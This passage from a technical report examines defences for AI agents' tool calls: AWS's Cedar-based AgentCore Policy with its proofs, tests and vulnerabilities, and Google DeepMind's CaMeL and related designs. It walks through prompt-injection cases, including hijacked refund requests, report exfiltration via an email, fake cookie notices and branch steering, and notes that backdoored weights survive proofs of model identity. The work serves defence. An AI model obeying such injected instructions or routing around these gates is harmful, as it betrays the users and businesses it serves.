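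One of the nine schemes certifies differential privacy by proving that a company ran DP-SGD correctly on a committed dataset. The guarantee is per record, so the company can still weaken someone's protection by putting many copies of their record into the dataset, and it doesn't need to know any test data to do this. Luck and colleagues suggest that people could sign their own records so that a company could not duplicate them, but they leave the design and its proof for later.

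For accuracy and fairness, the remedy is to change the order of the steps. The company first commits to its model, the regulator then draws fresh test cases at random, and the company produces its proof last. This stops the company from fitting the model to the test cases. The company may learn the cases during the audit, so the regulator needs new ones next time.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases this takes. Suppose the regulator wants an error rate of at most *t* and passes any model whose error on *n* test cases is at most *t* + *s*, where *s* is an allowance for chance. A model whose true error exceeds *t* + 2*s* then passes with probability at most 2e^(−2*ns*²). With *t* = 5%, *s* = 2% and 10,000 cases, the regulator passes models with up to 7% measured error, and a model with a true error above 9% passes less than once in 1,000 audits. Halving the allowance requires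 four times as many cases, and proving usually takes more computation as the number of cases grows. The calculation assumes that future claims resemble the population the test was drawn from, which may stop being true as customers or policies change.

### A known model can still behave badly

Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. This would stop a provider from submitting a careful model for testing and serving another. But the proofs would only show that the answers came from the evaluated model. Any dangerous behaviour the evaluators missed would still be in the served model, and if someone hid a backdoor in the weights before the commitment, the proofs would remain valid even when it activates.

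The shop's refund agent has the same problem. Suppose every tool call came with an exact proof that the committed model produced it from the messages it received. If one of those messages contained an injected instruction to request a refund and the model followed it, the proof would be valid, because the model did produce that request from those messages. The gate would still have to determine whether the shop should pay.

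## Cedar, a verified authorisation engine for agents' tool calls

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a gate of this kind called Policy. It is part of Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies build and host AI agents. Policy checks each tool call against the customer's rules before the call reaches a tool. It has been generally available since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed and modelled in the proof assistant Lean.

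### From a tool call to a decision

A program called the gateway sits between the agent and its tools. The agent sends its tool calls in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools and data. A login token accompanies the call and identifies the user. AWS's *Policy Overview* uses the example of a $450 refund to show how the gateway turns the token and the call into a Cedar request.

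| Part of the request | In the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | user-123 | login token |
| Action (what they want to do) | process a refund | tool name in the call |
| Resource (what they want to use) | this gateway | the gateway itself |
| Context (the details) | order 12345, amount 450 | arguments written by the language model |

Cedar then evaluates the customer's rules on this request. These two simplify an example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*:

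```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now };
```

The permit allows refunds under $500. The forbid blocks refunds more than 90 days after the order date. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, and denies everything else.

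### Amazon's reasons for checking outside the model

AWS argues that security engineers should treat a language model as untrusted, because nobody can predict its output and it does not reliably tell instructions from data. AWS therefore checks the tool calls, as the shop's refund gate does, so the check works whatever the model does.

AWS also describes the drawbacks of the alternatives. A fixed workflow removes the uncertainty, but it removes most of the reason for using an agent. People who must approve every action get tired and stop reading what they approve. Prompt injection can override instructions in the system prompt. Checks inside each tool are more robust, but with many tools the security rules are scattered across so much code that an auditor can hardly find them all.

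This is a good argument, and the gateway meets the needs of a run-time monitor because it intercepts the calls and the agent can't tamper with it. It also identifies the tools that the rules would always deny and leaves them off the agent's list. A model might still call a hidden tool after guessing its name or finding it in an injected instruction, but the gateway would deny the call.

Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests, so its rules can be evaluated quickly and software can analyse them mathematically. Such analysis is very hard for rules written in a general-purpose language like Python.

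### Seven properties proved in Lean

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes an executable model of Cedar in Lean and seven properties the team proved about it.

| Property | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|
| Forbid overrides permit | If any forbid applies, Cedar denies the request. |
| Default deny | If no permit applies, Cedar denies the request. |
| Explicit allow | If Cedar allows a request, some permit applied. |
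| Order independence | Reordering or duplicating rules never changes the decision. |
| Sound slicing | Evaluating only the rules that Cedar selects as relevant gives the same decision as evaluating all of them. |
| Validation soundness | A rule that the validator accepts never causes a type error. |
| Termination | Every Cedar function finishes. |

These theorems hold for any set of rules a customer might write. Those about decisions are easy to prove, because the model of the authoriser is only a few lines long. The model collects the forbids and permits that apply, and allows the request only if there are no forbids and at least one permit. If a forbid applies, the collection of forbids isn't empty, so the model denies the request. Default deny and explicit allow are equivalent, because Cedar denies whatever it does not allow.

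The validator was much harder to prove correct. Before rules go into use, it checks them against a schema that lists the tools and the type of each argument. For example, it should reject a rule that compares an amount with a name. The validator's proof takes up 4,686 of the project's 5,714 lines of proof, and AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* puts the work at 18 person-days.

Type errors matter because the engine ignores any rule that produces an error, as Cedar's security guide explains. Ignoring a permit is safe because it can only lead to a denial, but ignoring a forbid can let through a request that the rule should have blocked.

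The theorem rules out type errors if requests conform to the schema, but it does not rule out arithmetic overflow, which *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists as a separate source of errors. Suppose a rule forbids refunds when the amount times 100 exceeds 50,000. Cedar's whole numbers cannot exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, so for an amount of 10¹⁷ the multiplication fails and the engine skips the rule. No payment company would issue a refund that large, but the same error could matter for a tool that deletes records or changes a setting.

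### Random tests in place of a refinement proof

AgentCore's customers run Cedar's production engine, which is written in Rust, rather than the Lean model. The engine's main components have 15,693 lines of code, compared with the model's 1,673. The model gives exactly one answer to each input, so the Rust code refines it only if the two agree on every input. The seL4 developers proved refinement for their kernel, while the Cedar team tests for agreement using a method called differential random testing.

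A generator produces rules, stored data and a request, and the test program runs both the Lean model and the Rust code on them. If the answers differ, at least one of the two has a bug. The team runs each of its tests for six hours a day, and most of them cover millions of inputs in that time. This is practical because the Lean model typically takes only 6 microseconds to authorise a request, compared with 10 for the Rust code. AWS does not release a new version of Cedar unless the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date.

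Most of the difficulty is in producing useful inputs. If the generator made up the rules and the data independently, most rules would refer to things that do not exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error-handling code. The team's generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits it, then rules and requests that use the data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". A newer generator reduced this to 9.7%.

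The proofs and the tests found different bugs. The last column of the table counts the bugs that Disselkoen and colleagues list as missed by the tests.

| Component | Found while proving | Found by random tests | Missed by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Validator | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Rule parser | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Formatter | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Schema parser and programming interface | 0 | 0 | 3 |
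| Total | 4 | 21 | 9 |

One of the four bugs the team found while writing proofs made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Lean accepts a recursive function only with a proof that it terminates, and the team found this bug while trying to write that proof. Random tests had missed it because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

Testing found 21 bugs, but only ten of them by comparing the two programs. The other eleven were found by testing the Rust code directly, for instance by printing a rule, reading it back in and checking that it had not changed. The parser makes up about a quarter of the Rust code but has no Lean model, so it can only be tested directly.

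Some of the disagreements were mistakes in the model, which rejected the valid internet address "::", for example. Another arose because the Cedar language itself was unclear. An early version could measure the length of a text, but the two programs counted different units (the letter "é" can count as one character or two bytes). The team decided that the feature confused people more than it helped them, and removed it.

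Disselkoen and colleagues say they chose not to verify the Rust code directly because the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library, supported only certain styles of code, and sometimes failed on large programs. Programmers would have had to adapt their code to the tools at every release. The team also decided against running the Lean model itself, which Lean can compile to C, because few programmers know Lean, engineers would have had to debug machine-generated C, and a bug in Lean's compiler could have caused memory errors in a security product.

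These are reasonable choices, but they leave a gap that a refinement proof would close. Suppose *n* independent random inputs produce no disagreement. If the two programs disagreed on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after three million inputs without a disagreement, one can be fairly confident that the programs disagree on fewer than one in a million of the inputs that the generator produces. (The real tests steer towards code that they have not yet run, so the inputs are not truly independent.)

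An attacker doesn't pick inputs at random, though. The tests missed some bugs, including a faulty implementation of `in`, the operator that rules use to check whether someone belongs to a group, because the generator had never produced an input that triggered it. Agreement between the model and the Rust code also doesn't rule out mistakes they share, which are likely enough if the same people misunderstood the same point twice.

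### Flaws in the code around the engine

Cedar's theorems and tests are about the answer to a given request. Other software has to assemble the request, and in 2026 developers disclosed two flaws in such software that could lead to wrong decisions although the engine worked as designed. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.)

CVE-2026-49473 was a vulnerability in a package that connects Cedar to Express, a framework for building web servers. *CVE-2026-49473 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives the example of a site where only administrators may list all users, at `/users`, but anyone logged in may view a single user, at `/users/` followed by an ID. An ordinary user requests `/users/?x=1`. Express ignores everything from the question mark onwards when selecting which code to run, so it runs the code that lists all users. The package matched the whole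 address and treated "?x=1" as a user's ID, so it sent Cedar a request to view a single user, which the rules allow.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54442 · Npm · @Cedar-Policy/Authorization-For-Expressjs* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory. Version 0.3 fixes the flaw. The maintainers also advise against relying on the package alone when overlapping addresses need different permissions.

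CVE-2026-55772 was in CedarJava, which lets Java programs use the Rust engine. They exchange data as JSON, a common text format, and Cedar reserves the key `__entity` for references to things like users and groups. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55772 Detail*, CedarJava did not stop ordinary data from using this key. Suppose a service copies customer-written labels into a field called `approver`, and a rule permits a payment if `approver` is the user "manager". A label is text, so it should never equal a user. But if the customer could also choose the key and wrote `__entity`, the Rust engine would read the label as a reference to the manager and allow the payment.

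The attack works only if the attacker controls the keys and a rule uses the value. As a workaround, the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50975 · Maven · Com.Cedarpolicy:Cedar-Java* (2026), suggests checking each request against the schema. The theorem about the validator assumes that requests conform to the schema, and with this check, software enforces that assumption.

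Related code had similar mistakes. Another function in CedarJava did not escape quotation marks when it turned values into rule text. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50976 · Maven · Com.Cedarpolicy:Cedar-Java* (2026), an attacker could add "or true" to a permit's condition if a service built its rules from user input. The security company Aikido (2026) reported that a Go implementation of Cedar applied time-zone offsets backwards, so it would have read noon in a zone two hours ahead of UTC as 14:00 UTC instead of 10:00.

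AgentCore's gateway also has to translate messages into Cedar requests, though neither of the two main advisories mentions AgentCore. If a tool call contained the field `amount` twice, once as 450 and once as 4,500, the gateway could approve $450 and the tool pay $4,500, because some programs that read JSON keep the first value and others keep the last. A gateway can avoid this by forwarding the values it has read and checked, rather than the original text. Cedar's security guide similarly advises developers to normalise their inputs before calling the engine.

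### The $500 limit and repeated refunds

Even a perfect translation does not make the rules sufficient, because a limit on each refund does not limit the total. If a customer paid $400 for an order and the agent requests a $400 refund three times, Cedar allows all three and the customer receives $1,200. It must allow the repeats because it always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules.

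An application that uses Cedar directly could include in the request the total already refunded on the order. But AWS's *Schema constraints* states that AgentCore takes the details of a request only from the tool call's own arguments. The language model would therefore have to supply the total, which should not be trusted because the rule is meant to restrain that same model.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that forbids a transfer once the transfers in a session total $3,000. A shop could forbid a refund if the refunds requested for that order in the current session total more than $500. A first request for $400 would pass, but a second for the same amount would bring the total to $800 and fail.

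Whoever writes such a rule has to decide whether it adds up completed transfers or requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) retells an example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. A rule that adds up requests denies the third. The first rule fails because of the same race that defeated the gate with two servers, and it differs from the second by a single word. The drawback of adding up requests is that a refund still counts towards the limit if the gateway approved it but the payment company then rejected it.

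The total also covers only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller chooses the session ID and that each new session starts a new count, so a shop that starts a session for each conversation has no limit on the total across conversations. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls in a session is no defence against a determined caller, and its limits on totals have the same weakness. A rule can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so it would not add a second refund to one made two days earlier. To limit the total refunded on an order over its lifetime, the shop still has to keep that total in its own database and have the refund tool check it.

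Rules about history also lose one of Cedar's main advantages, because Cedar's analysis tools do not work on them. InfoQ reports that AWS built a separate language for this reason, instead of extending Cedar. The loss is serious, because such rules are easy to get wrong. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) sets out seven controls for a hypothetical banking agent, and several of the printed rules do not do what the text describes:

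- The agent should lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser. The printed rule permits trades *unless* there was contact in the last 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
- The trades in one session should not exceed $60,000 in total. The printed rule adds up an amount from the agent's price lookups and does not count the trades at all.
- Trades of $25,000 or more need the adviser's approval. But this rule is a permit, and so is the rule that requires a recent price. Since one permit is enough, an unapproved trade of $30,000 would pass if the agent had looked up a price in the last 30 seconds.

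The budget rule in *Authoring temporal policies* is a forbid policy, which no permit policy can override. The examples were for teaching and nobody lost money, but they came from the company that designed the language. A bank's compliance team would probably do no better without software to check its work.

### The 90-day limit and the order date

The rule against late refunds compares the current date with the order date. AgentCore supplies the current date, but the order date is an argument of the tool call, so the language model writes it.

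Suppose a customer placed an order on 1 March and asks for a refund on 1 August. The 90 days ended on 30 May. If the model writes 1 March in the tool call, Cedar denies the refund. If it writes 1 July, Cedar counts only 31 days and the forbid doesn't apply. The model might write the wrong date because it misread the order record, or because the customer's email gave that date. Cedar applies the rule correctly either way, but it can't check whether the date it receives is the real order date.

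The $500 limit does not have this problem, even though the model also writes the amount, because the amount is an instruction to the payment tool. If the call contains 450, the tool pays $450, so Cedar checks the amount that is actually paid. The order date, however, is a claim about a past event, and writing a different date in the call does not change when the customer placed the order. Rules about instructions are therefore much more dependable than rules about claims.

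AWS draws part of this distinction in its explanation of why it chose Cedar. In one example, platinum customers who order at least 50 items get a bulk discount. AWS notes that the customer's status comes from the login token, which the model can't alter, while the quantity comes from the tool call. It adds, correctly, that Cedar restricts such arguments to allowed values, but 50 is an allowed value even if the customer ordered five items. A wrong quantity does no harm if the tool reads the quantity from the order itself, or if the same call also places the order.

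One fix is to remove the date from the tool call. The agent supplies only the order number, and the refund tool looks up the date in the shop's database. This is simple and reliable, but it moves the rule into the tool's code, where AWS did not want rules to be.

Dogwood can keep the rule at the gateway by requiring that an argument match the result of an earlier tool call. AWS's documentation uses this to allow transfers only to an account the agent has already looked up. For refunds, the rule would require that an earlier lookup returned the same date for the same order number. It must match both, because otherwise the agent could look up a recent order and use its date for an old one.

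A match proves that the value came from the lookup, but the lookup may have been the wrong one. In the transfer example, an injected instruction could tell the agent to look up the attacker's account and then send money to it. The account number would match, so the gateway would allow the transfer. To prevent this, a system would also have to track the source of the lookup instruction.

### Rules translated from plain language

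Many people who know a company's refund policy can't write Cedar. AgentCore therefore lets them describe a rule in English, and a language model translates it into Cedar. The validator checks the translation against the schema, and then a tool called Cedar Analysis looks for logical errors. If either finds a problem, the system uses that feedback to correct the translation.

Cedar Analysis converts rules into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check whether a set of rules denies every request, it has the solver search for a request that the rules allow. If none exists, the rules deny everything. Otherwise, the solver returns an example of an allowed request.

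Torlak proved in Lean that five such analyses are sound and complete, meaning that they give the right answer for every set of rules that passes the validator. The proofs assume that the solver is correct. As with the authoriser, random tests check the production code against the verified versions. Each query takes under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve. The analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

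AWS's examples show the kind of mistake this analysis catches. A rule that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum can never apply, and its author probably meant "or". A rule that covers orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 applies to every order. The analysis can also compare two versions of a rule. In one example, the old rule denies bulk discounts on limited editions, while the new one denies them only for orders of more than 200 items. The new rule is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter, because it allows a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rule denied.

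None of this can establish that a rule matches what its author meant. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and then gives a rule with `amount < 500`, which denies a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid, and it neither allows everything nor denies everything, so those checks would not flag it. The tool could show that this rule differs from one using "less than or equal to", but only if someone first suspected a problem and wrote the second version.

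Ambiguous English causes larger errors. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against sentences of the form "allow when A or B and C". Suppose a shop allows a refund when the item is faulty or the customer is a platinum member and the amount is under $500. Under one reading, a faulty item qualifies for a refund of any size, and under the other, the limit applies to everyone. Both readings translate into valid Cedar. AWS tells users to verify that the generated rules match their requirements, which still takes a person who can read Cedar, though it is easier to read than most programming languages.

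### Calls that do not pass through the gateway

Like any monitor, Cedar can deny only the calls that reach it, and AWS specifies that the rules apply to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If an agent can run commands on a server where the payment company's access key is stored, it can bypass the gateway and request a refund directly from the company. The rules would remain in force, and the gateway's log would show nothing unusual.

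The customer has to close these routes when setting up the system. The most effective step is probably to give the payment key only to the refund tool behind the gateway, so that a request by any other route fails. The customer also has to turn on enforcement, because AgentCore has a testing mode that records each decision without enforcing it.

Rules about history work only if the gateway and all its tools are in the same AWS account and region. If a request passes through other software on the way, such as another company's gateway, that software must forward a token that links the request to its session, and the customer has to write the code for this.

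## CaMeL and the separation of instructions from untrusted data

Cedar can't check whether an order date came from the shop's database or from a customer's email, because a tool call contains values but no record of their origin. CaMeL, a design for AI agents from Google DeepMind, keeps such a record. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They assume a malicious email may fool a language model completely, and they limit what the agent can do when that happens.

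### Why there is no proof about the model itself

A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach it to follow the request and treat the email only as information, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, points out that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model keep the two apart. Proving that a model does so would also require a specification, which is hard to write because users often want an agent to act on what an email contains.

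*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't. But a low success rate is enough for someone who can send many emails. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance, 139 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success.

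### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model receives only the user's request and selects the actions to take. A quarantined model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. Its outputs go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass on without receiving their contents.

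In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of Python, before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the request "send the report to the address in Bob's email", the program might be:

```
email = find_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined("Which address does this give?", email, EmailAddress)
report = get_file("report.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=report)
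```

An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their capabilities.

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| email | Bob's message (untrusted) | the user and Bob |
| address | Bob's message, through the quarantined model | the user and Bob |
| report | company drive | the finance team |

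Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it. A policy for sending email might require that every recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

### What an injection in Bob's email can change

Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to delete the user's files and send the report to an outsider. Only the quarantined model reads them, and it can't delete anything because it has no tools. The program has no line that deletes files, and the email can't add one because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the email. For the same reason, the email can't change which file the agent sends.

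Injected text can still make the quarantined model return the outsider's address, and the program would then send the report there without any change to its planned steps. Debenedetti and colleagues found this weakness in Willison's original pattern and added the tags and policies to counter it. Because the outsider is not a permitted reader of the report, the interpreter denies the call or asks the user.

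The email can still direct the report to the wrong member of the finance team, or make the task fail by giving no valid address. A stricter policy could accept only addresses from trusted sources. But Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted email as a forged one would, so the user would have to approve this request every time.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee precisely. A plan is a program that determines which tools the agent calls, and in what order, given the results of earlier calls. An agent has *control-flow integrity* if its tool calls always follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. It is *CaMeL-secure* under a policy *S* if it also enforces *S* on every tool call. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the agent takes, but it can't add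 a branch.

The guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, so it doesn't protect a user who pastes malicious text into the request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) suggests screening requests for suspicious phrases, but attackers can often get around such filters by rewording the text.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the plan. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without policies on a task that tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model's plan was a program that went through the file's instructions and called the matching tool for each, which let the file choose the actions. Two injections succeeded this way, although the agent never departed from its plan.

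### Noninterference and what CaMeL guarantees instead

Information-flow control methods label data and restrict where it can go. Their classic goal is noninterference, which requires that certain inputs have no effect on certain outcomes. For example, changing a secret must not change what an outsider can observe, and changing an untrusted email must not change what the agent does.

Let *a*(*d*) be the sequence of tool calls an agent makes when the untrusted data is *d*. Control-flow integrity requires that *a*(*d*) is a possible run of the plan for every *d*. Noninterference requires that *a*(*d*₁) = *a*(*d*₂) for every *d*₁ and *d*₂. The plan "if Bob's email asks for a meeting, create a calendar event" satisfies control-flow integrity but violates noninterference, because whoever writes the email decides whether the agent creates the event. Researchers call this influence branch steering.

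CaMeL therefore provides a weaker property than noninterference, and that property rests on an argument from the design, not a theorem about the interpreter. Garby and colleagues note that Debenedetti and colleagues themselves call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

A run-time monitor can enforce noninterference, like other properties that compare runs, only through a stricter rule. Garby and colleagues do this in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and they proved in Lean that every program in the language has a form of noninterference, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running.

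Their theorem compares the probabilities of results instead of single results, because language models choose words at random. It also allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, because the interpreter sometimes stops a run. If runs with two different secrets fail to finish with probabilities *p* and *q*, the statistical distance between the distributions of their visible results is at most (*p* + *q*)/2. When every run finishes, the two distributions are identical.

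### Microsoft's FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, so later calls can depend on earlier results. When a tool returns data that is less trustworthy than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. FIDES passes trusted results to the planner directly.

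Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. One policy allows consequential actions only if no untrusted data influenced them. Another allows a message only if all its recipients may read everything in it.

FIDES can also let a little untrusted information reach the planner. For example, the planner can have a quarantined model answer yes or no to whether any email contains a meeting request, and then read the answer. A policy can permit this because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. An attacker can still choose the answer, as in branch steering.

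Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which means that secret data never flows directly into a place the attacker can see. An attacker may still infer secrets from which tools the agent called. If an agent emails the bank whenever an account is overdrawn, the email reveals the overdraft even if its text contains no account data. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid publicly visible tool calls after the agent has read anything secret. The compromise is reasonable, since direct copying is the easiest way to steal data. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic, an assumption that LLMbda avoids.

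### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Researchers usually test these designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases that contain an attack. The tasks take place in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against GPT-4o with no defence. FIDES allowed 21 without its policies and none with them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for an ordinary agent that has the same kind of policies but doesn't hide data in variables.

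| Environment | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

FIDES's task completion rate is 16 to 46 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. A better model recovers some of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), by a different team, reimplemented the FIDES policy and measured an attack success rate below 1%.

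Tallam and Miller cite an original task completion rate of 67% for CaMeL. Later reruns by developers of competing systems were less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on the banking tasks with two models. It completed 67% and 71% of them without policies, but only 37.5% with policies. The last figure has a margin of error of about 27 points because there are only 16 banking tasks, but it suggests that the policies prevent more tasks from being completed than the two-model design does.

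A score of zero successful attacks is limited evidence that CaMeL's policies work. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking environment. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a sensible plan for the task. Separating the models is generally enough to stop these attacks without policies. Only the other 47 combinations seriously test the policies, because the plan already contains the calls that the attacker needs.

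The strongest undefended models now resist most of the benchmark's attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to attacks designed specifically against it. A guarantee is most useful against such attacks, which a fixed benchmark can't cover.

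Stronger models also lose less by using CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can try something else when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already handles that case.

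### Agents that operate a computer

An agent that uses a mouse and keyboard normally looks at the screen after every click to decide what to do next. CaMeL's planner is not allowed to do this. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead have the planner write a program that anticipates what the screen may show. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, and another quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The answer determines which branch the program takes. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

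The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it kept up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance. This figure counts a task as complete if any of five tries succeeded. With a single try, the agent completed 31 of the 109 tasks, or 28%. The single-try result is closer to what a user would experience, because in real use something would have to recognise which try succeeded, and a failed try might already have changed files.

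The guarantee covers less here, too. A policy can check who will receive an email, but a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning, so Foerster and colleagues used no policies. They showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to an attacker's website while the agent was following its plan, which included closing cookie notices. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model check the first, but neither defence reliably stopped their attacks. They expect any defence against this problem to be probabilistic.

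The CaMeL version used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sends the planner the full history at every step.

### Leaks through timing, loops and errors

Tags follow values, but an agent's behaviour can also reveal information. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that repeats a web request a secret number of times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Errors that occur only for certain secrets also leak information, and so does the time a program takes to run.

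Tallam and Miller propose limiting the number of repetitions, returning errors as ordinary values so that the program continues in the same way, and making sensitive operations always take the longest time they might need. They don't report testing these fixes. The last one would probably slow an agent down a lot, because a language model's response time can vary by seconds. Costa and colleagues leave timing out of their model, as the seL4 developers did.

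Garby and colleagues found a more serious leak in how CaMeL handles failures. When a program fails, CaMeL retries it in a loop that runs outside the interpreter and doesn't track tags. Whether a policy blocked the program may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Most systems of this kind allow one bit to leak per run, but repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, retries inside the verified interpreter. It first runs the program on artificial data and corrects it there, so real data can't influence the corrections. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of CaMeL avoids the leak by not retrying.

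### False text in a permitted message

An injection can do harm without changing any tool call. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary. The agent then sends it as planned, without violating any policy. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this, and say a stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted as well. But then the agent couldn't send anyone a summary of ordinary emails.

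False text can also mislead the person who reads it. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent ignores the instruction but repeats it in its summary, and an employee follows it. Tallam and Miller recommend having another model check the agent's output, which may catch many such cases but comes with no guarantee.

### Policies and approval requests

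Somebody has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such rules. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations to end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies for hundreds of tools. They suggest a dedicated policy language with reusable rules, much as Amazon uses Cedar at its gateway.

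CaMeL's policies also apply to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. In its example, a security team's agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Run-time monitors can't enforce rules like this, about what must eventually happen. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every path through them. If some path leaves a ticket open, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the program. The translation allows loops to run any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs. It can establish only that the program makes the right calls, and the tools may still fail.

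When a policy can't decide, the agent asks the user, which brings back the approval fatigue that AWS describes. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the problem. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), products reduce interruptions either by trusting more actions or by relying on a correctly configured sandbox. Screening requests by risk could avoid both, but no product had adopted it.

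CaMeL's programs let a user approve a whole plan at once. In the example of Bob's email, however, the user would agree to send the report to whatever address the email contains before seeing the address, so the approval helps less than it seems to.

LLMbda lets the privileged model decide that the program may treat a particular untrusted value as trusted, which is called endorsement. It decides before seeing any untrusted data, so an injection can't influence the decision. With endorsement, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Without endorsement, the other two models completed five or six fewer runs each.

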